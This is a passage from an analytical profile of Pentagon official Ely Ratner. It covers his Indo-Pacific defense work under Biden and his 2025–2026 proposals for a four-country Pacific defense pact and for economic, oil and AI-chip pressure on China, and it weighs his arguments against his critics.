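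AUKUS was a White House project, and Ratner told ChinaTalk that it showed how political direction from the top could "move bureaucratic mountains". He said such direction did not come regularly on other defense issues involving China.

Cooperation with Japan and South Korea also depended on national leaders. The two countries have long quarreled over Japan's colonial rule of Korea, and relations improved in early 2023 only because President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida both took political risks. Biden hosted them at Camp David that August, and the three leaders promised to consult one another in a crisis. In December their militaries began sharing warning data on North Korean missiles in real time, and in June 2024 they held the first of a new series of joint exercises. Ratner worked at a lower level, leading the American side in the three countries' regular defense talks.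 At a round in Washington in April 2023, officials worked on the exercises and on sharing the missile data, which the three countries' leaders had said in November 2022 they intended to do.

The Wire China credits Ratner with helping to put together this "lattice work" of defense relationships. Officials soon had more openings than they could use, and he told Economy that they had to choose which ones mattered. South Korea was the weakest part of the lattice for dealing with China. Ratner and his colleagues tried to involve its forces in wider regional work, but Seoul remained focused on North Korea, so the results were, in his words, "very nascent".

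### Talking to the PLA and reporting on it

Ratner told senators in 2021 that talks with China's military should aim to manage crises and reduce risk. He expected little more, since the two sides disagreed even about what crisis hotlines were for. In August 2022 Beijing canceled several of the regular talks to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They stayed suspended until Biden and Xi, meeting in California in November 2023, agreed to restore them. Ratner's office then ran much of the process. Michael Chase, his deputy for China, hosted the first round of policy talks at the Pentagon in January 2024, and Austin met his Chinese counterpart in Singapore that May.

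The office had more control over what the Pentagon published. Congress requires an annual report on the PLA. The November 2021 edition projected that China could have at least 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, and the December 2024 edition put the current number at more than 600. In October 2023 Ratner also released declassified photographs and videos of Chinese aircraft flying dangerously close to American ones. He said there had been more than 180 such incidents in two years, more than in the previous decade. He had asked Congress in 2018 to require the publication of such images, and their release is perhaps the clearest case of Ratner carrying out one of his earlier proposals.

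### Arms and resilience for Taiwan

The administration wanted Taiwan to buy "asymmetric" weapons, such as truck-mounted anti-ship missiles, which are cheap, mobile and hard to find, so that a larger navy could not destroy them in the first hours of a war. Biden approved roughly $8.4 billion in arms sales to Taiwan over four years, according to PBS News' *The best case scenario for Taiwan from the Trump Xi summit*. He also began giving Taiwan weapons from American stocks, under a power Congress had created in late 2022. The first package, in July 2023, was worth up to $345 million, and two larger ones followed in 2024.

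Ratner put similar weight on civil resilience, meaning a society's ability to keep working under attack or blockade. He told ChinaTalk that even in good circumstances, Taiwan would have to hold out for some days before help arrived. Several US agencies worked on this with Taiwan, and the two national security councils were in direct contact. President Tsai Ing-wen had moved carefully because she was afraid of alarming voters. Lai Ching-te, who succeeded her in May 2024, spoke openly about the threat and chaired a resilience committee. Ratner thought the public had responded well. On a visit in 2026, he saw how fire and police departments were preparing and was shown the booklets that tell residents what to do. His evidence came partly from briefings at the interior ministry, which has an interest in showing progress.

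### The 2021 testimony and the charge of drift

On December 8, 2021, Ratner appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee with Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's top Asia official. Republican senators had asked for the hearing, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty Presses Biden Administration Officials on Taiwan, Indo-Pacific Strategy* (2021). Ratner's prepared text, *Statement By Dr. Ely Ratner* (Ratner, 2021), began with why Taiwan matters to the United States. He placed it at "a critical node within the first island chain", the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines that separates China's coast from the open Pacific. He said it anchored a network of allies and partners that was critical to vital American interests. He also cited its semiconductors and its democracy. A war over Taiwan was the Pentagon's "pacing scenario", the case it measured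 its forces against.

Two critics saw this as a change of policy. When the United States recognized Beijing in 1979, it acknowledged, without endorsing, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. It has also avoided saying whether it would defend the island, a practice known as strategic ambiguity. In Responsible Statecraft's *US official signals stunning shift in the way we interpret 'One China'* (2021), one critic called the statement "hugely reckless", arguing that a strategic asset is something to keep out of China's hands. In The National Interest's *Has Washington’s Policy Toward Taiwan Crossed the Rubicon?* (2021), the other argued that Ratner had supplied a reason to oppose even peaceful unification. Ratner had said that successive administrations affirmed the one-China policy partly because of Taiwan's strategic position. The second critic replied that Washington had recognized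 Beijing because of the mainland's importance.

Both made his wording slightly stronger. Responsible Statecraft applied "critical to the region's security" to Taiwan itself, though Ratner was describing the network. Ratner wrote that the policy rested "in part" on strategic reasons, but The National Interest left out those two words. Their objection still holds. If Taiwan anchors a network that the United States can't do without, losing it peacefully would do much the same damage as losing it in a war. The critics were also right about 1979. Ratner's sentence works better as a reason for *keeping* the policy, under which Taiwan has stayed out of Beijing's control for decades without a war.

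The administration said that nothing had changed. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Future of U.S. Policy on Taiwan* (2022), Kritenbrink said that Taiwan's future should be settled peacefully and in line with the wishes of its people. That position leaves room for unification if the Taiwanese accept it. The law that Ratner cited requires Washington to maintain the capacity to resist force against Taiwan, but does not commit it to using that capacity. Asked about an open promise to do so, Ratner gave his "personal view" that it "would not meaningfully strengthen deterrence". He had also avoided endorsing such a promise in his written answers that spring.

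Biden's statements were harder to explain. By the Global Taiwan Institute's count, he said four times that the United States would intervene if China invaded Taiwan, and each time officials added that policy had not changed. Two of those remarks came before the hearing, where Senator James Risch complained of "confused and varying statements" from senior officials, including the president. The case that policy drifted rests much more on Biden's words than on Ratner's, because only a president can order forces into a war. Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, repeated the charge in its *Trump’s Taiwan ‘negotiating chip’ remark sparks alarm over how far he’d shift* (2026), saying Biden's administration had been "lurching dangerously" toward an open commitment that could have started a war.

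No war over Taiwan broke out before Biden left office. Ratner told Economy in 2025 that he and his colleagues had been right to call an invasion neither imminent nor inevitable, and he credited their work on deterrence. The outcome is weak evidence for either side. In 2026, Ratner himself described reasons for Xi's caution that the Pentagon had not created, such as corruption in the PLA and politics in Taiwan and the United States.

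### What Ratner would have done differently

Ratner left office with the administration on January 20, 2025. When ChinaTalk asked what he would change, he said he should have had "less tolerance for timelines". When he asked how long it would take to build at a new location, he was usually told seven years. On that schedule, the Philippine sites announced in February 2023 would be ready in 2030. In 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the region, had warned that China might move against Taiwan by 2027. Ratner wished he had treated a few projects as emergencies, because he had seen the Pentagon move quickly when it wanted to.

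He also complained that the department measured progress by inputs rather than outputs, a distinction he credited to Admiral John Aquilino, Davidson's successor. When asked about missile production, he said, officials would say how many millions they had invested, not how many missiles would leave the factory and when. The distinction also applies to arms sales to Taiwan. A sale counts as an achievement on the day Washington approves it, but by 2024 Taiwan was waiting for about $20 billion worth of weapons it had already ordered.

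Senior leaders had too little time for Asia. China was officially the first priority, but Afghanistan, then Ukraine, then Ukraine and Gaza together took up their time, and much of the work on China fell to Ratner and his staff. Many of Biden's top officials had made their careers on terrorism, Europe or the Middle East, and few at the White House or the State Department knew enough about defense to give the Pentagon firm instructions. One of the podcast's hosts, who worked in the secretary's office at the time, remembered colleagues who refused to work on an issue because it was "Ely's stuff", and others who asked who cared about China. Austin's June 2021 promise of personal oversight therefore does not seem to have closed the say-do gap.

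Ratner's sharpest criticism was of the administration's response to the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. It entered American airspace over Alaska on January 28, and a fighter shot it down off South Carolina on February 4. Ratner said "unequivocally" that he had not supported the administration's approach. Officials knew that such balloons had flown over dozens of countries, and he thought they should have used this one to show Americans what China was doing. "We sat on our hands," he said. He wanted the wreckage displayed in the Air and Space Museum with a diagram of its spying equipment.

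The administration did say publicly that February that the balloons had passed over more than 40 countries. A louder campaign would also have had a drawback. Blinken had already postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon, and China's defense minister had refused Austin's call on the day it came down. Ratner's office was then trying to restart the suspended military talks.

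## The proposed Pacific defense pact and the case for pressure on China, 2025–2026

After leaving the Pentagon, Ratner became a principal at the Marathon Initiative and a senior adviser at Clarion Strategies, the consulting firm that Lloyd Austin co-founded. Marathon has ties to both parties. Elbridge Colby, who did much to shape the first Trump administration's 2018 defense strategy, worked there before becoming under secretary of defense for policy in the second.

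### A pact of four countries

In *The Case for a Pacific Defense Pact*, Ratner (2025) proposed that the United States, Japan, Australia and the Philippines sign a collective defense treaty committing each to help defend any member that was attacked. Washington already has defense treaties with the other three, so the main new obligations would be among Japan, Australia and the Philippines. For instance, Japan would promise to help defend the Philippines, and Australia would promise to help defend Japan.

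Ratner also wanted the allies to promise the United States more. In the essay, which Foreign Affairs published on May 27, 2025, he pointed out that the US treaty with Japan covers only territory that Japan administers. American leaders reaffirm at every summit that they will defend Japan, while Japanese leaders don't say whether their forces would help American ones elsewhere. Ratner thought allies should commit to supporting the United States in crises across the region and in defending US territory. He also thought they should give American forces firmer assurances about the use of bases and airspace, though not "a blank check".

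No headquarters currently plans or directs operations for all four countries. Ratner proposed creating one in Japan, Australia or Hawaii. In a July 2025 podcast, *Would an Asian NATO Be Good for America?* (Chivvis and Ratner 2025), he told Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment that the members would use the headquarters to write joint plans setting out who does what at each stage of a crisis, and then rehearse them.

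Much of this would extend existing bilateral arrangements. At Yokota Air Base, American and Japanese analysts jointly monitor Chinese activity in the East China Sea, and Australians and Filipinos could join them. A US-Philippine coordination center near Manila could add Japanese and Australian staff and monitor Chinese activity in the South China Sea. Forces from all four countries would move among bases in Japan, Australia and the Philippines and store weapons there in advance.

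South Korea was an obvious candidate to join later, but it would first have to turn more of its forces toward China and work more closely with Japan. India and Singapore could attend as observers. Ratner ruled out Taiwan because its membership would conflict with US policy and the other members would not accept it. He told Chivvis that Taiwan was a big part of what the pact should deter, but not the main part.

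An earlier attempt, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, brought together eight countries as far apart as France, Pakistan and the Philippines. It lacked unity and dissolved in 1977. Ratner thought a smaller group could now succeed because its members had all come to fear China. In 2016 the Australian government considered a foreign attack on its territory "no more than a remote prospect". By 2024 it said it could no longer count on ten years' warning of a war, and early in 2025 Chinese warships sailed around Australia and held live-fire exercises in the Tasman Sea.

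The allies had also begun to work directly with one another. Japan and Australia signed an agreement that lets each country's forces operate in the other, and in 2023 they exchanged visits by F-35 fighters. Japan was completing a similar agreement with the Philippines. Ratner's remaining reason was that both American political parties now wanted allies to contribute more.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with the 2020 CNAS study, in which Ratner and his colleagues wrote that an "explicitly anti-China alliance" would fail. The subtitle of the 2025 essay calls for "a New Asian Alliance to Counter China". Part of the difference is scope, since Ratner and his colleagues were assessing the whole region in 2020, while the pact would start with the three most willing allies. Circumstances had also changed by 2025, above all in the Philippines, where Duterte was still president in 2020. But some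 of Ratner's evidence is older than the study, including Japan's 2013 warning about Chinese activity and the island bases China built in the 2010s. Ratner doesn't mention the earlier judgment in the essay, so it is unclear which events changed his mind.

### The objections

Jimin Park, a graduate student at Georgetown, argued in RealClearWire's *The Case Against a Pacific Defense Pact* (2025) that the pact would provoke China without deterring it. Park expected Beijing to see the pact as containment, build up its forces and put economic pressure on the members, as it had on South Korean companies when Seoul cooperated with the United States on missile defense. Park also noted that Chinese ships harassed Japan, Australia and the Philippines even though all three already had treaties with the United States.

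Ratner responded to this kind of objection on Chivvis's podcast, saying that Beijing would dislike the pact because it would get in the way of Chinese plans. He said the region was heading for conflict if the United States and its allies did too little. CSIS's *The Case for a Pacific Defense Pact* summarizes a separate interview in which he said that Beijing was likely to behave badly with or without a pact.

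Park makes a good point about harassment, but it doesn't show that treaties fail to deter war. Chinese crews have used water cannon on Philippine boats without openly attacking the Philippines, and the American treaty may be one reason they have gone no further. The pact would also have difficulty dealing with harassment. Its members would have to agree on whether ramming a supply boat counts as an attack, and Ratner sets no threshold in his essay.

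Chivvis accepted that a pact could strengthen deterrence, but asked how much more was needed. Ratner answered that deterrence had been strong under Biden, but "we can't hit a pause button on PLA modernization". That is a reason for the allies to keep improving their forces, but it doesn't explain why they need a treaty to do it.

Ken Jimbo, a professor at Keio University and former adviser to Japan's National Security Secretariat, debated the pact with Ratner in *Foreign Affairs* (*Should Asia Make It Official?*, Jimbo and Ratner 2025). Jimbo argued that the flexible network Ratner had helped build was already working, and that a treaty might disrupt it, put off India and South Korea, and create a commitment that China "would certainly test". Ratner replied that the existing arrangements were too informal, and that if military staffs had prepared together under a formal pact, leaders would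 have "real-time options for collective defense" in a crisis.

Ratner is right that it's hard to write a serious war plan around an ally that hasn't said whether it will fight. But he had also written that, for Japan and Australia, the practical difference between their present cooperation and mutual defense was small and "shrinking by the day". If so, they would take on few new commitments by signing a treaty but would also gain little from it, since they could get much of the shared intelligence and training without one.

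Australia's promise to the Philippines would be the hardest to obtain. Chivvis suggested that Australian strategists might see the South China Sea as a secondary or tertiary interest, not worth a war with China. Park cited a 2024 Lowy Institute poll in which Australians ranked France above the Philippines as a potential security partner. Park also feared that Manila would take more risks if three other countries backed it. Ratner answered that the cooperation was already happening, and that many people in the three countries, including some in government, had written to thank him for the essay. The letters are weak evidence, because people who disliked the idea had less reason to write.

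Ratner's argument was stronger on the United States. Washington is already bound by treaty to all three countries, so the pact would make only a small legal difference. The Libertarian Institute's *Americans Must Oppose the Establishment of an East Asian NATO* (2025) nevertheless called it a "grotesque escalation" of American commitments. In practice, a shared headquarters and larger stores of weapons would make it harder for a president to stay out of a war.

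Japan's constitution is a more concrete obstacle. Article 9 bars the use of force except in self-defense, and Jiji Press' *Ex-U.S. Official Calls for Collective Defense Pact in Indo-Pacific* (2025) identified it as the largest constraint on Japanese membership. A reinterpretation under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe allows Japan to help defend another country, but only if the attack also threatens Japan. Ratner agreed that going further would not be easy but said it was worth the effort because inaction would make conflict far more likely. That is a reason for Japan to change its rules, but it does not solve the problem of winning political approval for the change.

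Ratner also told Jiji that a pact might prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. People in Japan and South Korea were openly discussing whether their countries should be able to build them, and he thought a long-term American commitment would reassure both. The argument works better for Japan, because his plan initially excludes South Korea.

Ratner didn't expect a pact before the end of Trump's second term, but he wanted defense officials to prepare for one in the meantime. In an interview excerpted in The Marathon Initiative's *Ely Ratner Quoted in The New York Times* (2025), he said of America's regional partners that "staying in place won't be enough". He objects to the name "Asian NATO", partly because the pact would not cover the whole region and partly because Beijing uses the phrase to turn people against the idea.

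### Pressing on China's weaknesses

Even on Ratner's schedule, the pact was years away. His next large essay, *The Fault Lines in China's Power* (Ratner and Danby 2026), was about pressure that Washington could prepare or apply sooner. The essay, which *Foreign Affairs* published on June 10, started from the trade war of 2025. Two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs on April 2, Beijing restricted exports of seven rare-earth elements. China does 90 percent of the world's rare-earth processing, and American carmakers and weapons manufacturers depend on it. Trump later walked back his tariffs in return for a one-year reprieve.

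Ratner and his co-author, Nick Danby, concluded that China had spent years preparing ways to hurt the United States, while Washington had prepared very few ways to hurt China. They argued that finding other suppliers would take years and that Beijing could find new things to withhold in the meantime, so they wanted the United States to "go on offense".

Ratner and Danby proposed pressing only on weaknesses that matter to China's leaders and are hard for them to fix. They suggested looking for these in Beijing's own plans, which show what Xi is spending money to repair. American policy must also be able to affect the weakness, which rules out China's aging population. The benefits must outweigh the harms, including retaliation and harm to civilians, so they rejected any attempt to worsen China's food insecurity.

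China's dependence on exports meets the first condition well. Household consumption is about 40 percent of its economy, against a world average of roughly 60 percent, so Chinese factories have to sell much of their output abroad. China has called for more domestic consumption in every five-year plan since 2006, but its trade surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion in 2025. Ratner and Danby proposed that rich and developing countries coordinate tariffs to protect industries such as steel, ships and batteries, and penalize goods that China routes through third countries.

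Ratner and Danby would hold financial pressure in reserve. Nearly 70 percent of China's trade uses dollars or passes through dollar-based institutions, and China owes about $900 billion in dollar debt. Cutting large Chinese banks off from dollars would also hurt the United States and its allies, so Washington would announce in advance what could trigger it: a major cyberattack on American infrastructure, an armed attack on an ally, or export restrictions that seriously endangered the US economy. The last threshold is troublesome because they say financial pressure need not be used in a trade war, yet China's rare-earth controls came close to meeting their description.

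Ratner and Danby also suggested using oil as leverage in a crisis. China imports about three-quarters of its crude, and roughly 90 percent of that arrives by sea through a few Indonesian and Malaysian straits. They proposed sanctions on shippers and insurers, and naval exercises to show that the United States could stop tankers. They acknowledged that China had more than 100 days of reserves and had seemingly absorbed the disruption from the 2026 war in Iran. Ratner told ChinaTalk that contacts in China described a country near "the end of their rope", but also that Beijing had spent years preparing for a long war. It is therefore uncertain how well oil pressure would work, and Ratner wanted US intelligence agencies to study it.

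The essay departs from "The China Reckoning", in which Campbell and Ratner warned against trying to weaken China. Ratner and Danby say they don't want regime change, and they describe the pressure as limited and proportional. But they want Beijing to spend more for worse results, which is a way of weakening it.

### Chips and self-improving AI

Ratner and Danby's main example of immediate pressure is restricting China's access to advanced chips, which the CNAS study had also supported. They wrote that without such chips China "cannot build or deploy AI systems, precision weapons, or the offensive cybertools" its military needs. This is too strong, since China already has all three, and the same essay describes its missile arsenal as a threat to American forces. A more defensible claim is that fewer and worse chips limit the size of the AI systems China can train and the number of copies it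 can run.

They also raised the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human help. Each improvement would make the next one easier, so the first country to develop such systems "could enjoy an enduring and compounding advantage". They therefore considered the size of the American lead as important as having one. They didn't estimate when this might happen or explain why the country in second place couldn't catch up by copying, though they said China already copies.

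They meant distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. They listed it with chip smuggling and the use of data centers outside China as ways around the controls. To close these gaps, they proposed restricting Chinese access to American computing over the internet, acting against shell companies and unlisted subsidiaries, and stopping the servicing of older chip-making machines. They wanted the Netherlands and Japan to match American rules on equipment. If the two governments refused, Washington could claim authority over foreign products made with American technology.

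Ratner and Danby opposed the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to Chinese companies. They saw little sense in denying China the machines to make chips while selling it the chips. American AI companies were also short of computing power, so each chip sent to China was one they could not use. The shortage argument holds as long as manufacturers can't make enough chips to meet demand. Ratner and Danby asked Congress to write stricter limits into law so that no president could trade them away.

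Critics say the controls pushed China to make its own chips and cost American companies revenue. Ratner and Danby replied that Beijing had already decided to become self-sufficient and had spent more than $150 billion on the effort, but its chips still lagged several years behind. They argued that the controls made the effort slower and more expensive, and that limits on computing power had "hamstrung" Chinese AI models.

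The evidence from late 2026 supports a weaker claim, that the controls may have kept China's AI industry from catching up but did not hamstring it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest released American models. The real gap was wider, because the leading American companies also had stronger models that they hadn't released.

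Whether a lead of some months justifies the drawbacks depends heavily on the argument about self-improvement. A few months could decide the outcome if the first country to reach it gains a growing lead, but would matter much less if progress stays gradual. Chip controls also can't stop distillation, which requires access to a model's answers, so keeping the lead would require measures against copying too.

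Ratner does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or alignment, but he has commented on AI in war. In April 2026, according to The Marathon Initiative's *Ely Ratner Quoted in Semafor* (2026), he said that the fighting in Iran had revealed a revolution in military affairs and that the United States was "way far ahead" in integrating AI into warfighting. The war showed what American forces could do against Iran, but it was less informative about how far they lead China, whose forces were not fighting.

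### Trump, Taiwan and the war in Iran

Ratner saw the H200 sale as part of a wider accommodation of China. The administration had also softened its support for Taiwan and written of "strategic stability" with Beijing in its 2026 defense strategy. Shortly before Trump's visit to China in May, Ratner (2026) granted in *Trump’s strategy of accommodation with China is a historic mistake* that there was "an alluring logic to hitting pause" until the United States was stronger. But he thought it was a mistake to expect China to show restraint in return. Later that month, in a comment reproduced in The Marathon Initiative's *Ely Ratner Archives*, he predicted more contact between the two militaries in the near term, along with more Chinese coercion of American allies.

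Ratner was in Taiwan a few days after the summit. Trump had spoken of the island as a bargaining chip, and Ratner told ChinaTalk that this was "still a very fresh wound". He rejected the idea that doubts about American help would make Taiwan prepare harder. He said Taiwan can't build a force able to fight the PLA alone for long, so its people's willingness to fight depends partly on believing that help might come. He also objected to the postponement of arms sales, because a stronger Taiwan would mean less risk for American troops. He repeated a claim that money spent on Taiwan's military does more for the United States than the same money spent on the US military, but admitted he had no calculation to support it.

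Ratner's strategy depends on help from allies he expects to be reluctant. He told ChinaTalk that they would not stick their necks out against China while Trump was making deals with Beijing, and that they would stay cautious even under a friendlier president in 2029, because another Trump might follow. He expected them to be most reluctant on technology controls, trade controls and Taiwan. But the plan in "The Fault Lines in China's Power" needs Dutch and Japanese equipment controls, coordinated tariffs and perhaps Australian limits on iron ore. Ratner and Danby wrote that shared interests could outweigh the allies' frustration, a more hopeful view than the one he gave on the podcast.

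The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, worried Ratner for military reasons. In *The Iran war is eroding America's China deterrent*, he and Joe Costa of the Atlantic Council counted three aircraft carriers in or on their way to the Middle East and none operating in the Indo-Pacific (Costa and Ratner, 2026). More than a third of the Air Force's E-3 radar planes were committed to the war. They warned that interceptor missiles and the radars that detect incoming fire could take years to replace. They gave even more weight to the American deaths and the strain on the forces, which were postponing maintenance, compressing training and giving troops too little time at home. The carrier Gerald R. Ford, for example, faced a deployment of perhaps 11 months, possibly a record.

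Ratner did not think a Chinese attack was close. In The Marathon Initiative's *Ely Ratner Quoted in The Economist* (2026), from late March, he called a move on Taiwan in the near term "more possible today than it was two months ago" and said that the medium-term risk was rising substantially. In June he told ChinaTalk that the chance of an invasion had gone "from very low probability to low probability", and that the war had not been a turning point for Asia. His emphasis had softened, but both statements allow for a small immediate risk and a larger one later if the United States doesn't rebuild its stocks.

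The Washington Free Beacon's *The False Choice Between Deterring China and Defeating Iran* disputed the trade-off, rejecting the argument that Trump should end the campaign quickly for the sake of deterring China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Iran War Taught China About Fighting the United States* credited American forces with achieving each of their objectives. But it concluded that Iran's use of economic pressure in response, by disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, would make such methods more attractive to China. That conclusion fits Ratner and Danby's warning about economic leverage better than it fits the fear of a sudden invasion.

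Some experts welcomed the calmer relations with China that Ratner criticized. The Atlantic's *Donald Trump’s Nixon Moment That Wasn’t* names Jessica Chen Weiss, a former State Department official who had found Biden's policy too hawkish, among those who saw a chance to persuade Democrats to soften their China policy. Defense Priorities wants to shift more of the defense burden to capable allies, especially Japan and South Korea, to keep the region stable with less risk of war. Ratner also wants allies to do more, but alongside American forces and under joint plans.

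Lower tension might also make it easier to agree on limits for AI. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) urged Trump to seek further measures against accidents. At the May summit the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and security. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, thought this agreement might prove the summit's most important result, according to CFR's *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*.

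Ratner opposes making concessions to keep the peace, but he does not object to talks. He told Chivvis that a Pacific pact would need military contacts with China alongside it. In June he told the Wall Street Journal that China was making "incremental changes to the status quo that add up over time". If those changes continue during a calm period, the United States may be in a weaker position when the calm ends. But Ratner also told Semafor that Xi was waiting and would prefer to gain Taiwan peacefully, which gives Washington some time to rebuild its missile stocks and find other sources of rare earths before it risks another confrontation.
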